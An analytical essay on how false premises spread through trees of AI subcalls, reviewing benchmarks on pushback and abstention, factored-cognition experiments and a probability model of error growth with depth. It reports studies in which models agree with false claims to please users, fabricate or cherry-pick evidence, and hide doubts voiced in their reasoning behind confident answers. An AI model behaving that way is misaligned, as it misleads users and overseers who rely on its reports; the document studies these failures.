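Agreement with true claims also tended to rise as the wording got stronger. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it rose from 80% under the neutral wording to 91% under the strongest. If we count every failure to dispute a false claim as support for it, the model was about five times as likely to support a true claim as a false one when the question was neutral, but only about 2.2 times as likely when it was a demand. A parent that asserts its premise more forcefully therefore gets less information from the reply.

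The measured rates can be used in the earlier calculation, in which a parent was 60% confident that trial T found fewer falls. For the unequivocal wording, a typical correction rate is about 70%. If the subcall still answers 95% of sound questions directly, a direct answer justifies raising the parent's confidence to about 83%.

Models may do better on ordinary claims than these rates suggest. Most of the 13,000 came from a game that rewarded players for writing claims that were hard to judge, and a model rather than real users wrote most of the queries. The average also doesn't show how much the results vary by subject. A subcall will presumably correct more false premises in a field that the model's training covered well, and a model is unlikely to have learned the results of one obscure trial.

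### Questions that make no sense

A model has to know who won which medal to correct the question about the wrestler. Other false premises take less specific knowledge to correct, because they treat something that doesn't exist as real or measurable. BullshitBench, a test by Peter Gostev, consists of questions like this. One is about the "fiduciary intensity" of a board resolution, which sounds like a legal concept but isn't one. Version 2 has 100 questions in software, finance, law, medicine and physics. They all use real terminology and look legitimate.

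Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) grade every response as clear pushback, partial recognition or accepted nonsense. Arena, a company that ranks AI models, published results for 88 configurations, where a configuration is one model at one level of reasoning. Clear pushback ranged from 2% to 91%:

| Model | Clear pushback |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 78% |
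| GPT-5.4 | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2% |
| Mistral Large | 2% |

The test covers models from early 2026 and before. Newer models did not always do better, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse than its predecessor. Larger models did better on average, but DeepSeek V3.2, with 685 billion parameters, scored far below Qwen 3.5, with 397 billion. Arena concludes that developers can probably train models to challenge broken premises. The gaps between companies make this plausible, though the test doesn't identify which training choices produced them.

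In a decomposition tree, the choice of model could therefore matter more than any detail of the parent's wording. The correction rates of 90% and 20% in the earlier example both fall within this range. An engineer who saves money by using a small model for subcalls may also be switching from a model at the top of the table to one at the bottom.

Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, an independent critique, argues that the scores mix two abilities, noticing the nonsense and refusing to play along with it. The grading rules give the lowest mark to a response that treats the nonsensical term as a metaphor and then answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that "fiduciary intensity" is "not a standard legal term", then defined it anyway and built a scoring scheme around it. All three judges gave this response zero. An automated search for phrases such as "not a real concept" found explicit signs of detection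 in about 6% of the lowest-graded responses (194 of 3,242). The search was crude, but the effect on the results looks small. Moving those responses up to the middle grade would raise OpenAI's average from 0.769 to 0.782 on a 0-to-2 scale, and Anthropic's from 1.352 to 1.364.

Ashita Orbis also examined the judges, which disagreed to some extent on 30% of responses. The Gemini judge almost never used the middle grade. The GPT judge scored OpenAI's models 0.26 points higher than the other two judges did, but the Claude judge showed no such bias toward Anthropic's models. The broad ranking seems to hold despite these problems, but a gap of a few points between two models may mean little.

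Whether the grading is too harsh for a decomposition tree depends on how the parent uses the reply. If the parent's script extracts only a number, it discards the remark that "fiduciary intensity" isn't a standard term, so the score of zero is fair. A parent that reads the whole reply could use the remark to revise its question. For that parent, an early, explicit correction followed by something useful might be better than a flat refusal, but the grading gives little credit for the useful part.

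### Does reasoning help?

Models caught somewhat more false premises in Sathyanathan and colleagues' claims when they reasoned before answering. Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points. At the strongest wording, all six models disputed more false claims with reasoning on, with gains ranging from 3.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 18.7 points for Qwen 3 8B. Part of Qwen 3 8B's gain came from disagreeing more in general. With reasoning on, it disputed 67% of false claims instead of 55%, but it agreed with only 70% of true ones instead of 77%.

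Reasoning also made the models give fewer neutral responses, even to claims that were partly true and partly false, for which neutral was correct. On these mixed claims, the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 18.5% to 5%. In a decomposition tree, a neutral reply at least gives the parent a reason to check again.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets with over 35,000 questions that a model should decline to answer definitively. False premises are one of six reasons for declining, and others include missing information and questions that nobody can answer yet. A response counts as abstention if it admits ignorance, expresses uncertainty or points out what is wrong with the question. To isolate the effect of reasoning, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two ordinary models with versions given further training to reason. The reasoning versions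 abstained 24% less on average, and giving them more room to reason generally made abstention worse while improving their accuracy on answerable questions. Across models in general, size made almost no difference to abstention.

The 24% drop covers all six kinds of question, so it doesn't measure how reasoning affects false premises specifically. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, did better than GPT-4o on two of the datasets with questionable or false premises, though not overall. Reasoning could plausibly help with a false factual premise, because a model that thinks for longer has more chances to recall a fact that contradicts it. It could plausibly hurt when information is missing, because there may be no such fact to recall, and the model can use the extra steps to invent what it needs.

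BullshitBench also leaves it unclear whether reasoning helps. Arena reports that extended reasoning reduced clear pushback for most model families other than Anthropic's. Ashita Orbis compared 25 pairs of configurations and found that reasoning helped in 8, hurt in 11 and made little difference in 6. Where it hurt, the responses had often become longer, and longer responses are more likely to bury an objection under an answer. Gemini 3 Pro opened its response to one question with a direct refusal when it didn't reason, but with reasoning it called the question "magnificent" and built an answer from several theories. Ashita Orbis interprets this as deeper understanding that the grading fails to reward. In a decomposition tree, though, the second response would still give the parent an answer to a question that has no valid answer.

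### Doubts that don't reach the answer

Doubts about a premise can also appear in a model's reasoning but not in its reply. Sathyanathan and colleagues read the reasoning and replies in 240 cases where GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen 3 32B supported a false claim, taking 30 cases per model for each of the four wordings that presuppose something. The reasoning included uncertainty in 57% of the cases. In 82% of these uncertain cases, the model then made small errors while gathering evidence for the claim, and its later steps built on those errors until it reached a coherent and confident conclusion.

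In 43% of the failures, the model's reasoning showed it choosing supportive facts, omitting contrary ones or misrepresenting them. In about 12%, the model fabricated evidence, almost always in response to requests for a piece of writing. Sathyanathan and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the models treat agreement as what the user wants, and that training to produce a single correct answer pushes them towards firm conclusions even when the evidence is weak.

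Kirichenko and colleagues also found that reasoning models often gave definitive final answers after expressing uncertainty in their reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to explicitly refuse to answer the unsolvable ones.

A person using a chatbot may be able to open the reasoning and see the doubt, but a parent in a decomposition tree often can't. In Lumer and Paul's system, for example, the parents read the subagents' results without the reasoning that led to them. If the 57% figure carried over to such a system, more than half of the accepted false premises would be doubted in reasoning that the parent doesn't receive.

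### Questions from a user and questions from a parent

All of these tests present the question as if it came from a user. A subcall gets its question from a parent, and it isn't clear whether this would raise or lower the failure rates. If models accept false premises because they tend to agree with users, a subcall might accept fewer when its prompt identifies the sender as another program. But it might accept more if it treats the premise as already checked by a parent with access to more of the task. Many systems put the parent's message where a user's message would normally go, so the subcall may treat the two the same way.

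Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delegation*, studied questions that parent models actually wrote. The study's prompts ask for several separate facts, such as the publication years of five books. In one arrangement, a single model searches the web for all of them. In another, called forced delegation, a parent without web access sends each item to a subcall that starts with a fresh context and can search. The parent and its subcalls use the same underlying model. For facts that predate the end of the models' training data, both arrangements were 77% accurate. For more recent facts, the single model got 75% right and forced delegation got 66%.

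One cause was that parents added their own details to subquestions, and these were often wrong for recent facts. When a parent had to find the release year of *The Calamity Club*, a new novel, it instructed a subcall to find the release year of the "most notable film or short film" with that title. The user's question contained no such premise. The parent failed to identify the book, guessed that it was a film and included the guess in its instruction. The subcall had a search tool that could have exposed the mistake, but its instruction directed it to look for films.

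The 9-point gap doesn't measure how often subcalls accept false premises, because other faults contributed to it, including subcalls that failed to report when a website had blocked them. Stojanovska and colleagues also studied naturally occurring errors rather than planted ones, so they had no fixed set of false premises against which to count corrections. A more direct test would put the same false premise into a user's question and into a parent's instruction, then compare how often the model corrects it in each case.

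Such a test would also need to record how the parent handles a correction. In another of Stojanovska and colleagues' examples, a subcall correctly reported that the novel *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016. The parent had the year as 2022 and concluded "Subagent is wrong" in its reasoning.

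## Does answering subquestions in isolation hide false premises?

Whether a subcall can correct a false premise depends partly on where the contrary evidence is. If a question assumes that Hawking won a Nobel Prize, a model can correct it from general knowledge, without any more context from the parent. Sometimes only the parent has the evidence. Suppose the clinic keeps a log of patients' falls, and a parent that has skimmed the log asks a subcall "Why have falls risen since the clinic started using drug A?" If the log shows no rise, the subcall would need to see the log to correct the question. For some premises, nobody has the evidence. If no trial has tested drug B in people over 95, no call can refute the premise of "Why does drug B work better in people over 95?", although a careful one could reply that it found no support for it.

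Isolation does the most damage in the case of the log, because more context would have let the subcall correct the question. A search tool reduces the damage when the evidence is public, such as a published report on trial T. It can't find a private log, a remark the user made earlier, or a result from another subcall.

As a rough illustration, suppose general knowledge is enough to refute six out of ten false premises, three more require the parent's files, and the last requires new research. If a call corrects 70% of the premises it has evidence against, a call with the parent's files corrects about six of the ten and an isolated call corrects about four. Tests such as MultiHoax, whose questions contradict facts on Wikipedia, mostly measure correction from general knowledge, so they provide little evidence about this gap.

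### What isolation costs when the plan is sound

*Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* measured the effect of isolation on ordinary questions. It covered nine models and 1,433 questions from six datasets, and almost every question needed several facts. The researchers checked every decomposition by hand, so a bad plan can't explain the errors. For "Which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital city?", the plan is to find the founding members, then their capitals, then the northernmost of those.

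Each model answered every question from memory in three ways: directly, by working through the whole plan in a single call, and by answering each subquestion in a separate call. The separate calls did not include the original question or the other steps, except for earlier answers that the program inserted into later subquestions. In a final call, the model then answered the original question from the list of subquestions and answers.

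Isolated answering mostly helped the six smaller models, which had between 7 and 72 billion parameters. It beat direct answering in 33 of 36 combinations of model and dataset, and raised one 72-billion-parameter model from 31.7% to 61.0% on the dataset Bamboogle. For the three strongest models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash), it reduced accuracy in 16 of 18 combinations. GPT-5.1's accuracy was as follows:

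| Dataset | Direct | Whole plan in one call | Isolated subcalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle | 84.5% | 87.8% | 87.0% |
| Mintaka | 86.2% | 86.9% | 82.2% |
| HotpotQA | 73.7% | 72.5% | 70.7% |
| CRAG | 65.0% | 63.8% | 62.0% |
| FRAMES | 72.3% | 72.1% | 65.9% |
| MuSiQue | 53.9% | 54.3% | 46.1% |

On MuSiQue, GPT-5.1 scored 7.8 points lower when it answered subquestions in isolation than when it answered the question directly. Following the same plan in a single call did not lower its score. This suggests that the drop came from answering the subquestions separately rather than from splitting the question. The single-call version also included some worked examples, which may account for part of the difference.

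These results don't measure the effect of false premises. The researchers removed logically flawed questions from most of the datasets. They also instructed the subcalls to answer every question, preferably in one to three words, and to give their best guess if unsure, so correcting a false premise would have violated the instructions. The 7.8 points therefore show only that a strong model uses the surrounding context when a question is sound. That context probably also helps with spotting unsound questions, but nobody seems to have measured this.

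### Disagreement as a warning

The researchers also used the comparison between methods to detect errors. Their system answers each question twice, once directly and once through a decomposition, and another model judges whether the two answers mean the same thing. If they don't, the system replies "I don't know". With isolated subcalls on MuSiQue, this check flagged 60% of GPT-5.1's wrong direct answers, and 68% of the answers it flagged were wrong. Its F1 score was 0.64, compared with 0.38 for asking the model whether it was sure. The check used almost six times as many tokens as a direct answer.

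Disagreement between a direct answer and one reached through subquestions can reveal an error that no check of individual subquestions would find. Asked directly for the birth date of the artist who did the cover of *The Savage Frontier*, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the correct date. When it followed the plan, it named the wrong artist, Keith Parkinson, and returned his birth date. "When was Keith Parkinson born?" is a sound question, like the one about Nancy Reagan, so only the conflict between the two dates revealed the mistake.

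How well this check would work for a false premise depends on where the premise came from. In the clinic's tree, the parent introduced the claim of fewer falls when it split the question. A direct call that answers "Should a clinic move its older patients from drug A to drug B?" never receives that subquestion, so it might well recommend staying with drug A, and the conflict between the two answers would prompt a second look. But the same model produces both answers, so if the false claim that trial T found fewer falls comes from the model itself, it can affect the direct answer too. The check is even weaker for yes-or-no questions, because two unrelated mistakes can easily produce the same answer.

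A false premise in the root question affects both routes. Asked how old Hawking was when he won the Nobel Prize, a model that accepts the premise might invent 52 on one route and 47 on the other. The system would then reply "I don't know", which avoids giving a false age but doesn't correct the premise. The check fails completely if both routes give the same answer. "In what year did Einstein win the Nobel Prize for relativity?" has a false premise, because he won it mainly for explaining the photoelectric effect, but both routes would probably return 1921. Sampling the direct answer repeatedly can also miss a false premise when the samples agree.

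The researchers acknowledge that their check can't detect a wrong answer that a model gives on every route. This happened often on CRAG, where the check missed about 60% of GPT-5.1's wrong direct answers. The published figures imply that roughly a quarter of the answers on which the two routes agreed were wrong. Disagreement doesn't identify the right answer either. When GPT-5.1's direct answer differed from its answer with the plan, both were wrong 67% of the time. A parent that receives conflicting answers therefore has a reason to re-examine its premises, but shouldn't simply switch to the other answer.

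### What isolation keeps out

Isolation also has a benefit, because a subcall can't be influenced by a mistake it never receives. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 1,200 multiple-choice questions and a model from the Claude 1.3 generation. The study compared ordinary step-by-step reasoning with two kinds of decomposition. In one, the model wrote and answered its subquestions in a single context. In the other, called factored decomposition, it answered each subquestion in a fresh context.

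Radhakrishnan and colleagues then added a remark in which the user suggested a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by 21.3 points with ordinary reasoning, by 29.1 points with subquestions answered in a single context, and by only 9.2 points with subquestions answered in fresh contexts. Writing out subquestions therefore gave no protection unless the model answered them without seeing the user's suggestion. The model never mentioned the suggestion in its reasoning, even when the suggestion had evidently influenced its answer. The researchers therefore treat the smaller drop as a sign of faithfulness, meaning that the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer.

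In the clinic's case, suppose the user writes "I've heard that drug B prevents falls, so should we switch?" A single call that receives this message may be biased towards agreeing. If the parent instead sends an isolated subcall the question "How many falls did patients have on each drug in trial T?", the subcall can report the figures without being influenced by the rumour. This protection depends on the parent keeping the rumour out of the subquestion. If the parent sends "Why did trial T find fewer falls on drug B?", isolation does harm, because the subcall receives the premise without the parent's evidence against it.

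Radhakrishnan and colleagues also tested faithfulness by inserting a mistake into one step of the reasoning, letting the model regenerate the later steps, and recording whether the final answer changed. It changed for 9.6% of questions with ordinary reasoning and for 33.6% when subquestions were answered in fresh contexts. The higher rate suggests that the model really uses its subanswers, which makes it easier to audit but also means that a bad subanswer does more harm. The inserted mistakes were not false premises, but a model that relies this heavily on its subanswers would presumably also rely on one that contains a false premise.

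Factored decomposition was also less accurate when nobody suggested a wrong answer, at 81.8% compared with 86.0% for ordinary reasoning. Some of its subquestions made no sense without more context, and when one of these got no answer, the model sometimes asked it again instead of fixing it. A parent that repeats questions this way would also waste a subcall's correction of a false premise. All of these results come from one old model, so the percentages may not hold for current ones, but a suggestion can't influence a subcall that never receives it, whatever the model's age.

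### Judging arguments one step at a time

If subcalls can't see the whole, perhaps other isolated workers could check the steps afterwards. Ought (2020) tested this with people. An expert on its staff read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it. Some claims were true and others false, and the expert had to be at least 90% sure which. The expert then built an argument for the claim from subclaims, each supported by short quotations from the review. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotations meant to undermine the argument.

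Each judge received one step. Some judged a subclaim from its quotations. Others assumed all the subclaims were true and estimated how likely the main claim was, while other judges tested the subclaims. At least four people judged each step, and Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed. The analysis covered 2,722 judgments and 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. Judges who saw the claim without an argument did no better than chance.

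For arguments with subclaims, the best setting rejected 24 of the 25 false claims, but also 14 of the 24 true ones. It required a value close to the lowest estimate for each step to exceed 23%, and Ought chose both that value's rank and the threshold after seeing the data. With a more ordinary rule, which required the 25th percentile of the estimates to exceed 50%, the process accepted 9 false claims and rejected 12 true ones. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but the best setting rejected 24 of 25 false claims in large part because its rule rejected most claims, whether true or false.

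Different judges often gave very different estimates for the same step. Their average was above 50% for most steps, even when the claim was false. A parent that uses a single subcall to check a step gets one estimate from this wide range, and the average suggests it will lean towards accepting the step.

One of the false claims was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "rich kids" and "brats", which made the claim look plausible. The full review made it clear that they were immature adults, one of them a college graduate. Ought describes the pattern in terms of probabilities. If *S* is the false claim, *q* the quotation and *t* the full text of the review, then

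P(*S* | *q*) > 0.6, but P(*S* | *q*, *t*) < 0.1.

Both estimates can be reasonable because they rest on different evidence. A judge who accepts the claim after reading only *q* may have made no mistake. The subcall without the clinic's log is in the same position, and making it more careful or intelligent wouldn't supply the missing text.

An obvious remedy is to let someone who has read the whole text send the judge the relevant part. Ought's second expert had this job but could quote only about 200 characters, and the evidence that the activists were adults was scattered through a review of perhaps 5,000 characters. Some flaws couldn't be shown by quotation at all. In another argument, the main claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread. The subclaims showed only that the reviewer was excited to see the film spread despite a ban in China, and that excitement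 was about its artistic treatment of history. The expert had no sentence to quote that would show the evidence for the political claim was missing. Judges overlooked missing evidence in 8 of the 9 false claims they accepted under the more ordinary rule.

Ought proposed letting the second expert write explanations as well as select quotations, but hadn't tested this. The experiment was small and exploratory. The same expert wrote each claim and the argument for it, and some judges saw several steps of one argument. But the judges had help, which most subcalls lack, from an opponent who had read the whole review.

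### Evidence that arrives too late

Giving a subcall more context at the start doesn't help if the important evidence turns up after the subcall has finished. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects to factored cognition on these grounds. He describes a person's understanding as a huge number of small routines that stay inactive until something relevant triggers them. He compares a routine to someone who has been quiet in a meeting for some time, but objects immediately when a colleague proposes an idea that the quiet person tried last week without success. In factored cognition, that person would have delivered a report and gone home before the idea came up.

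Suppose that, in the clinic's tree, the subcall explaining why patients on one drug had fewer falls has finished. The subcall comparing prices then opens the report on trial T to find the dose, and the summary states that falls didn't differ between the drugs. The subcall leaves this out of its answer because it doesn't affect the price. The sentence would have shown the subcall on falls that its explanation was wrong, but that subcall has already finished. The parent receives both answers with no sign that one subcall read evidence against the other's answer. A person working on both questions would probably have noticed the contradiction.

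One reply is that this is a problem to solve rather than a reason to give up on factored cognition, and Byrnes describes himself as only cautiously pessimistic. A designer can also keep the workers available for follow-up questions. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* describes a scheme in which the parent receives a subcall's reply along with a pointer, which is a label, such as @2, for the subcall's state at that moment. The parent can use the pointer to send a follow-up message, and it then receives another reply and a new pointer, @3, while @2 remains usable. Messages to other subcalls can also include pointers, so the subcall on prices could send a question directly to the subcall on falls. The idea comes from a stronger version of HCH, the scheme in which a human consults endless copies of himself. The stronger version is poorly suited to people because nobody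 can return a person to an earlier state of mind, but a program can save and reload a model's context.

Pointers let a finished subcall contribute again, but only if another call queries it. In Byrnes's meeting, the person who hears the proposal decides that it is relevant. With pointers, the parent or another subcall has to decide, and it may miss a connection that the finished subcall would have recognised. In the clinic's tree, the subcall on prices would have to judge that a sentence about falls might matter elsewhere before it had a reason to pass it on.

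The parent could avoid guessing by sending every new finding to every subcall that has already finished. For the clinic's three subquestions, this would add at most three messages. If the 1,772 subagents in Lumer and Paul's example finished one after another, the parent would send about 1.6 million. Each message would also give an isolated subcall a little more of the shared context that isolation was supposed to keep out.

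## How does the damage grow with the depth of the tree?

A false premise deep in a tree changes the root answer only if every parent above it uses the affected answer. A deeper tree gives parents more chances to drop each false premise, but it also has many more subquestions in which false premises can occur. A small probability model shows which effect is larger.

### Corruption from the bottom up

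Let *e* be the probability that a subquestion has a false premise and its subcall answers it without flagging the problem. If 10% of subquestions had false premises and subcalls answered a quarter of those without flagging them, *e* would be 0.025. Let *b* be the number of subquestions each call poses. Let *s* be the pass-through probability, the chance that a corrupted answer from a subcall corrupts its parent's answer. Suppose for now that these values are the same everywhere in the tree and that the events are independent.

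A subcall at the bottom poses no subquestions, so its answer is corrupted with probability *x*(0) = *e*. One level up, an answer stays sound only if the subcall hasn't accepted a false premise in its own question, which has probability 1 − *e*, and none of the *b* answers it receives has corrupted it. Each of those answers does harm with probability *s*·*x*(0), so all *b* are harmless with probability (1 − *s*·*x*(0))^*b*. The same reasoning applies at every height *h*:

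*x*(*h*) = 1 − (1 − *e*)(1 − *s*·*x*(*h* − 1))^*b*

If the root question is sound, the factor 1 − *e* does not apply to the root, and the root answer is corrupted with probability 1 − (1 − *s*·*x*)^*b*, where *x* is the value for the subcalls directly below the root.

With *e* = 0.025, *b* = 3, *s* = 0.5 and three levels of subquestions, the chance of a corrupted answer is 2.5% at the bottom, 6.1% one level up, 11.2% directly below the root and 15.8% at the root. The table gives the root error for other depths and other values of *s*.

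| Levels | Subquestions | Trees with an unflagged false premise | Root error, *s* = 0.2 | Root error, *s* = 0.5 | Root error, *s* = 0.92 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 7% | 1.5% | 3.7% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 12 | 26% | 2.4% | 8.9% | 23% |
| 3 | 39 | 63% | 2.8% | 16% | 54% |
| 4 | 120 | 95% | 3.1% | 25% | 88% |
| 6 | 1,092 | over 99.9% | 3.4% | 45% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 88,572 | over 99.9% | 3.5% | 72% | over 99.9% |

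About 63% of the trees with 39 subquestions contain at least one unflagged false premise (1 − 0.975^39), but the root error ranges from about 3% to 54% depending on *s*. The number of false premises in a tree is therefore a poor predictor of whether its root answer is wrong.

### Why the product of *b* and *s* matters

A false premise *d* levels below the root reaches it with probability *s*^*d*, and there are *b*^*d* subquestions at that level, so the expected number of false premises that reach the root from that level is *e*(*bs*)^*d*. If *bs* is below 1, each extra level contributes less than the one above it. With *s* = 0.2, the contributions are 0.015, 0.009, 0.0054 and so on. They add up to 0.0375 even in an infinitely deep tree, so the root error can't exceed 3.75%. The recursion gives a limit of about 3.5%, because it counts a root answer corrupted by several false premises only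 once.

If *bs* is above 1, each extra level adds more to the root error than the last, until the error has little room left to rise. With *s* = 0.5, it levels off at about 77% rather than 100%, because a parent with three answers, most of them corrupted, may still ignore all the bad ones. With *s* = 0.92, it levels off above 99.9%. The change at *bs* = 1 is gradual. When *bs* is exactly 1 (*s* = 1/3), the root error rises slowly to a little over 22%.

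Halving *e* roughly halves the root error at any depth when *bs* is below the threshold of 1, but above it, lowering *e* mostly delays the damage. With *s* = 0.92, corruption grows about 2.76-fold per level while it is still rare, so halving *e* lets a designer add less than one level before the damage is as bad as before. Lowering *s* enough to bring *bs* below 1 would protect the tree at any depth.

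The value of *s* depends on how the parent uses its answers. In the clinic's tree it is close to 1, because fewer falls was the only reason to pay more for drug B. It is also close to 1 in arithmetic, since one wrong term usually gives a wrong total. It is lower if the parent can reach the same conclusion from other answers. It may also fall as *b* grows, because a parent with ten answers may rely less on each of them than a parent with three.

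In the model, every answer is either sound or corrupted, which suits a recommendation better than a count. In Lumer and Paul's example, a parent launches a subagent for each of 1,772 entries. With *e* = 0.025, about 44 of the results would be corrupted. A total based on all the results would almost certainly be wrong, but perhaps only by a couple of per cent.

### One premise shared by a whole branch

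The recursion assumes that false premises occur independently, but they often don't, because a subcall that accepts one tends to write it into its own subquestions. Suppose "Why did trial T find fewer falls on drug B?" is one of three subquestions directly below the root of a three-level tree. It has 12 subquestions beneath it, so one mistake by the root call can affect 13 of the 39 subquestions.

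Sharing a premise in this way can lower the root error. Suppose that 2.5% of subquestions still rest on an unflagged false premise, but that each false premise always affects a whole top-level branch. Then only 7% of trees contain one, instead of 63%, and the root error with *s* = 0.92 falls from 54% to 6.7%. At the same average rate, clustering makes affected trees rarer but makes at least a third of each one useless.

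In practice, though, inheritance increases the number of false premises in a tree rather than just rearranging them. It also defeats cross-checking. For example, suppose a parent goes wrong only if at least two of its three answers are corrupted. If each answer is independently corrupted with probability 2.5%, the parent goes wrong about 0.18% of the time. If all three inherit the same premise, they are corrupted together, and the parent goes wrong 2.5% of the time, about 14 times as often. The answers also appear to corroborate one another, so *s* may rise.

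Inheritance could help in one respect, because 13 subcalls could correct the same premise. If each independently did so 70% of the time, the chance that none would correct it would be about one in six million. Real trees won't come close to this, because some of the 13 subquestions don't state the premise and copies of one model tend to miss the same mistakes. If the copies always missed the same mistakes, the chance would be 30%, the same as for a single subcall. A correction from the bottom of the branch also has to pass up through subcalls that have already accepted the premise.

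### How readily do agents pass on an error?

Everything so far depends on *s*, which is hard to measure. The closest evidence comes from studies of how errors spread between agents. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counts an agent as having adopted a falsehood if its output entails the falsehood or relies on it, meaning that the conclusion would fail if someone removed or negated the falsehood. Under this definition, a parent that recommends drug B has adopted the claim about falls even if it never mentions falls.

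They then fitted a model, similar to those used for epidemics, in which an agent that has adopted a falsehood gets one chance per round to pass it to each agent that reads its output. In a one-way chain of five agents, the fitted probability of passing it on was 0.92, and the highest value in the table above comes from this result.

The 0.92 figure is a weak basis for estimating how often a parent believes a false premise. To get a clean signal, Xie and colleagues used a meaningless random codeword and counted an agent as infected only if its output contained that exact codeword. The figure therefore measures how reliably agents copied text. Agents in the chain also had a chance to copy the codeword in every round, whereas a parent in a tree may read each answer only once. When the researchers fitted the model to runs with meaningful false claims, they got 0.593 for one chain framework and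 0.985 for another. In the three-level tree, these values would give root errors of 23% and 61%. Both values are well above the threshold for three subquestions per call.

Another of their experiments is closer to the false-premise case. They put a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source into the first agent's instructions, then ran six agent frameworks with teams of three or four. In five of the six, every agent ended up using the notice in every run. In the sixth, the average was 89.2%. A reviewer on the team did not reliably stop the spread. But because the notice was in the first agent's instructions, the agents may have had more reason to trust it than a premise in an ordinary question.

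How far an error spread depended heavily on where it started. In two frameworks where a central agent directs the others, an error that started with the central agent reached every agent. An error that started with a worker reached 9.7% of them in one framework and 15.9% in the other. The tree model has a similar asymmetry. With *s* = 0.2, a false premise directly below the root corrupts the root answer 20% of the time, while a false premise three levels down corrupts it 0.8% of the time.

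### Evidence that later agents repair errors

Some evidence suggests that the damage can shrink with depth. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) tested 500 chains of two or three agents on ten topics, including photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original prompt and all the earlier answers, then wrote its own version. The researchers split every answer into single claims and scored how poorly the claims were supported, from 0 to 1. In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last.

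Much of this improvement may come from the choice of models. The reported averages imply that GPT-5.3 always went first in the main runs and LLaMA-3-70B, which had the lowest score of the three, always went last in the longer chains. When Jamshidi and colleagues varied the order, chains that ended with LLaMA scored 0.263 and 0.271, while those that ended with GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338. GPT-5.3 averaged 0.418 when it went first in the main runs, so later agents probably repair some errors, though not as much as the headline result suggests.

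The repairs also slightly lowered factual accuracy, from 0.789 to 0.769, because agents removed or distorted some true claims as well as false ones.

Their analysis of individual claims gives another rough estimate of *s*. From one agent to the next, 21.3% of the tracked claims were errors that survived unchanged, 7.3% were errors that got worse, and 19.4% were errors that survived in a weaker form. If we count only the unchanged and worse errors as passing through, *s* is about 0.29. If we include the weakened ones, it is about 0.48. With three subquestions per call, *bs* would be between 0.86 and 1.44, so the damage might level off or keep growing.

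These percentages are only loosely comparable with *s*, partly because the researchers' categories include true claims that an agent wrongly changed. The agents could also catch errors more easily than most parents can, because each rewrote a full answer to a question it could read. In a tree, the parent wrote the subquestion and may have introduced the false premise itself. The study's design includes planted errors and chains of five and seven agents, but the paper reports no results for them.

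Better models won't necessarily have a lower *s*. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that the safety of agent systems depends on how the agents are connected, claims that large models reach near-total consensus and correct almost no errors, while small models stay more independent. It attributes this to capable models writing more persuasive reasons, which makes other models more likely to defer to them. If this holds for trees, a stronger model might accept fewer false premises but pass on a larger share of those it accepts.

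### Why a test based on loops misses the damage

Xie and colleagues also propose an early test for whether a falsehood will spread. They represent the agents as a matrix *A*, with a 1 wherever one agent reads another's output. The matrix has a spectral radius, *ρ*(*A*), which is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues and shows how strongly a signal grows as it circulates. If *β* is the chance of passing the falsehood on and *δ* is the rate at which agents drop it, the test predicts that a small error will spread when

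*β*·*ρ*(*A*) > *δ*.

*ρ*(*A*) is 2 for a central agent that exchanges messages with four workers, but zero for a tree in which answers only travel upwards. If the calls in the tree are numbered from bottom to top, each call reads only calls with lower numbers. All the 1s in the matrix therefore lie on one side of its diagonal, so its only eigenvalue is zero. The test then predicts that no falsehood will spread, even with *β* = 1. It predicts the same for the one-way chain of five agents, although the codeword reached 92% of the agents in that chain.

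The test doesn't apply here because it measures growth from circulation. In a group discussion, a claim can return to the agent that made it and gain support each time. An answer in a tree moves up once and never returns, so the damage comes from many answers converging on one parent. The recursion captures this through *b*. It also allows new false premises at every level, while Xie and colleagues' model follows a single falsehood from one starting point. Their test could apply to a tree if parents and subcalls held long exchanges, because the messages would then form loops.

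### Blocking errors between calls

A system can also lower *s* by checking messages before other agents use them. Xie and colleagues built a layer that intercepts every message between agents, splits it into single claims, and compares each one with a record of claims it has already confirmed and their sources. The layer passes on claims that follow from the record and returns claims that contradict it to the sender, with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite. It handles the remaining claims according to its mode. The mode that uses the least computation forwards them tagged as uncertain, and the strictest sends them all to a verifier.

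Averaged over three frameworks and several kinds of planted falsehood, the layer kept the falsehood out of the final output in 89% of runs in its lowest-token mode and 94% in its strictest. The lowest rate for a single combination was 58.3%. The strictest mode used about 58,000 tokens for each usable, uninfected result, compared with about 21,000 for the lowest-token mode.

The ability to block messages was essential. When the researchers kept the checks but removed the blocking, only 3.1% of runs avoided the falsehood, about the same as the 2.2% with no protection. This matters for trees because a parent can receive a warning about a premise and still use the answer.

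In one framework, the cheapest mode reduced the fitted chance of passing on an error from 0.42 to 0.07. If *s* fell by the same amount in a tree with three subquestions per call, *bs* would drop from 1.26 to 0.21, and extra depth would add very little damage.

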